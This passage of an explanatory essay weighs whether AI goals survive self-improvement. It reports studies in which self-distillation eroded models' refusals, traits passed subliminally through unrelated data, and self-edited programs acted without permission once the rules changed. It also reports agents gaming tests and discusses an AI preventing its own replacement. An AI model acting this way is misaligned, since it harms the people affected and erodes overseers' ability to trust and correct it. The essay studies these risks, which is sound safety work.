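Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tried this with 20 harmful requests that their models initially answered safely or refused. The extra text was a single word, "Excellent". They then tested the models on 440 different harmful requests. One model, Phi-4, complied with 26 per cent of them before the training and 94 per cent after it. Another, Qwen3, went from 31 to 97 per cent. The models did not get worse at mathematics or at following ordinary instructions.

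Adding the text "I like Owls" also made the models much less safe, but adding "Do not help with my request" did not. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent when a simulated user praised its refusals and gave it other friendly feedback. This effect grew with model size, up to the largest Qwen3 model tested.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggested that this happens because the extra text slightly changes the first few words of the teacher's answer, which largely determine whether the model refuses. The student would then learn this change, and the next round would add to it. As an illustration, if each round increased the odds of a compliant opening by a fifth, odds of 1 to 99 would become roughly even after 25 rounds.

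Here every round pushes the model in the same direction, and its first answers would pass any safety check, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind rare, fresh errors.

These percentages are close to a worst case because the researchers reported each model's least safe stage of training, excluding stages where it had begun to produce nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models less safe, but harmless requests that the researchers selected using an already misaligned model did. The researchers tested only two families of fairly small models, and did not show that models also become less safe when a company uses self-distillation to improve their skills.

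A model can also pass on traits through text that has nothing to do with them. This is called subliminal learning, and Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. The usual experiment, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it, has four steps:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
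3. Train a student model on the answers.
4. Ask the student about cats.

*Mechanist* (2026) reports that researchers usually remove answers that might be connected to the trait before training the student. Even so, a student trained only on numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extended this to pictures. Each of 56 students trained on numbers from a teacher with a particular trait, such as an animal, a colour or an art style. In 53 of them, the student's representations of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's trait. The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved, hated or merely thought about the thing. The teacher's attitude made more difference to the students' written answers. The student named crimson as its favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it, and in 3 per cent when the teacher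 hated it.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, which will often be true of an AI and its successor. People who check the training data may miss a trait that it carries. Good traits might pass to a successor in the same way, but nobody has shown that this happens reliably enough to preserve a goal. The cause is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If so, companies might avoid the problem by using a different training method.

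### When the rules change after testing

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports a controlled test of context change. Language models repeatedly edited small programs to make them run more efficiently. Each program had to check that it had permission before taking any protected action.

Programs could save money by remembering that permission had been granted and checking again only if the permit's version number changed. Programs that did this passed every test. The researchers then let someone else withdraw permission without changing the version number. The original programs still worked, because they checked every time. But of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now acted without permission. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

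In a further experiment, the researchers ran 48 searches that kept an archive of earlier programs, using some code from the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in use through 100 rounds because it had scored highly under the old rules, even though the archive already contained a correct program. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new rules and continued the search, all 48 searches ended with a correct program. On a separate set of tests, 3 of the 48 final programs still acted unsafely.

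Detecting a failure did not always stop it. Some systems keep the current program running if every proposed replacement fails its tests, even when the current program has failed too. This left an unsafe program in use 14 times in one comparison. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases.

The results support both sides. Programs that had passed every test became unsafe when conditions changed, as Yudkowsky expected. But people could correct the programs because they knew what had changed, they had kept a version that still worked, and the programs had no way of resisting.

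### How much of the work does AI do?

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not think the pace had doubled yet.

Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The Next Web also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as saying that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete on its own had been doubling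 about every seven months, and more recently about every four.

These figures describe AI that helps human researchers, not AI that rewrites itself without them. But a researcher who uses code written by Claude may not understand everything the code does, and a model's goals depend on its training as well as on the code that people review.

### Eighty rewrites and a billion

Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that rewrites itself a million or a billion times, with nobody able to correct it. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds on SWE-bench, and the other experiments mostly lasted between three rounds and a few hundred steps. Even 80 changes without a failure would show only that the risk of failure per change was probably below about 4 per cent. An AI with a 4 per cent risk per change would almost certainly fail within a few hundred changes.

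Agents also lost abilities, stopped refusing some harmful requests and gamed their tests, often within a few dozen steps. These experiments support his view that if an AI modified itself a billion times by the same methods, and nothing corrected it, there would be no reason to expect its original goals to survive.

He argued that an AI with a corrupted goal would have no reason to repair it, but in the experiments people made the repairs from outside, using tests, warnings, further training and old copies. These repairs were often incomplete, but people could make them without the AI's agreement. AI companies correct their models in a similar way, and Leike's account suggests that this can correct cheating and deception.

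Trained models have been useful for years with goals that nobody would call exactly right. Developers could tolerate this partly because a faulty model could not stop them from replacing it. No experiment has tested what happens when an AI can prevent its replacement, and such an experiment would be hard to run safely.

In a 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic described a future in which only computing power limits the pace of self-improvement. Rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*. The company said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI.
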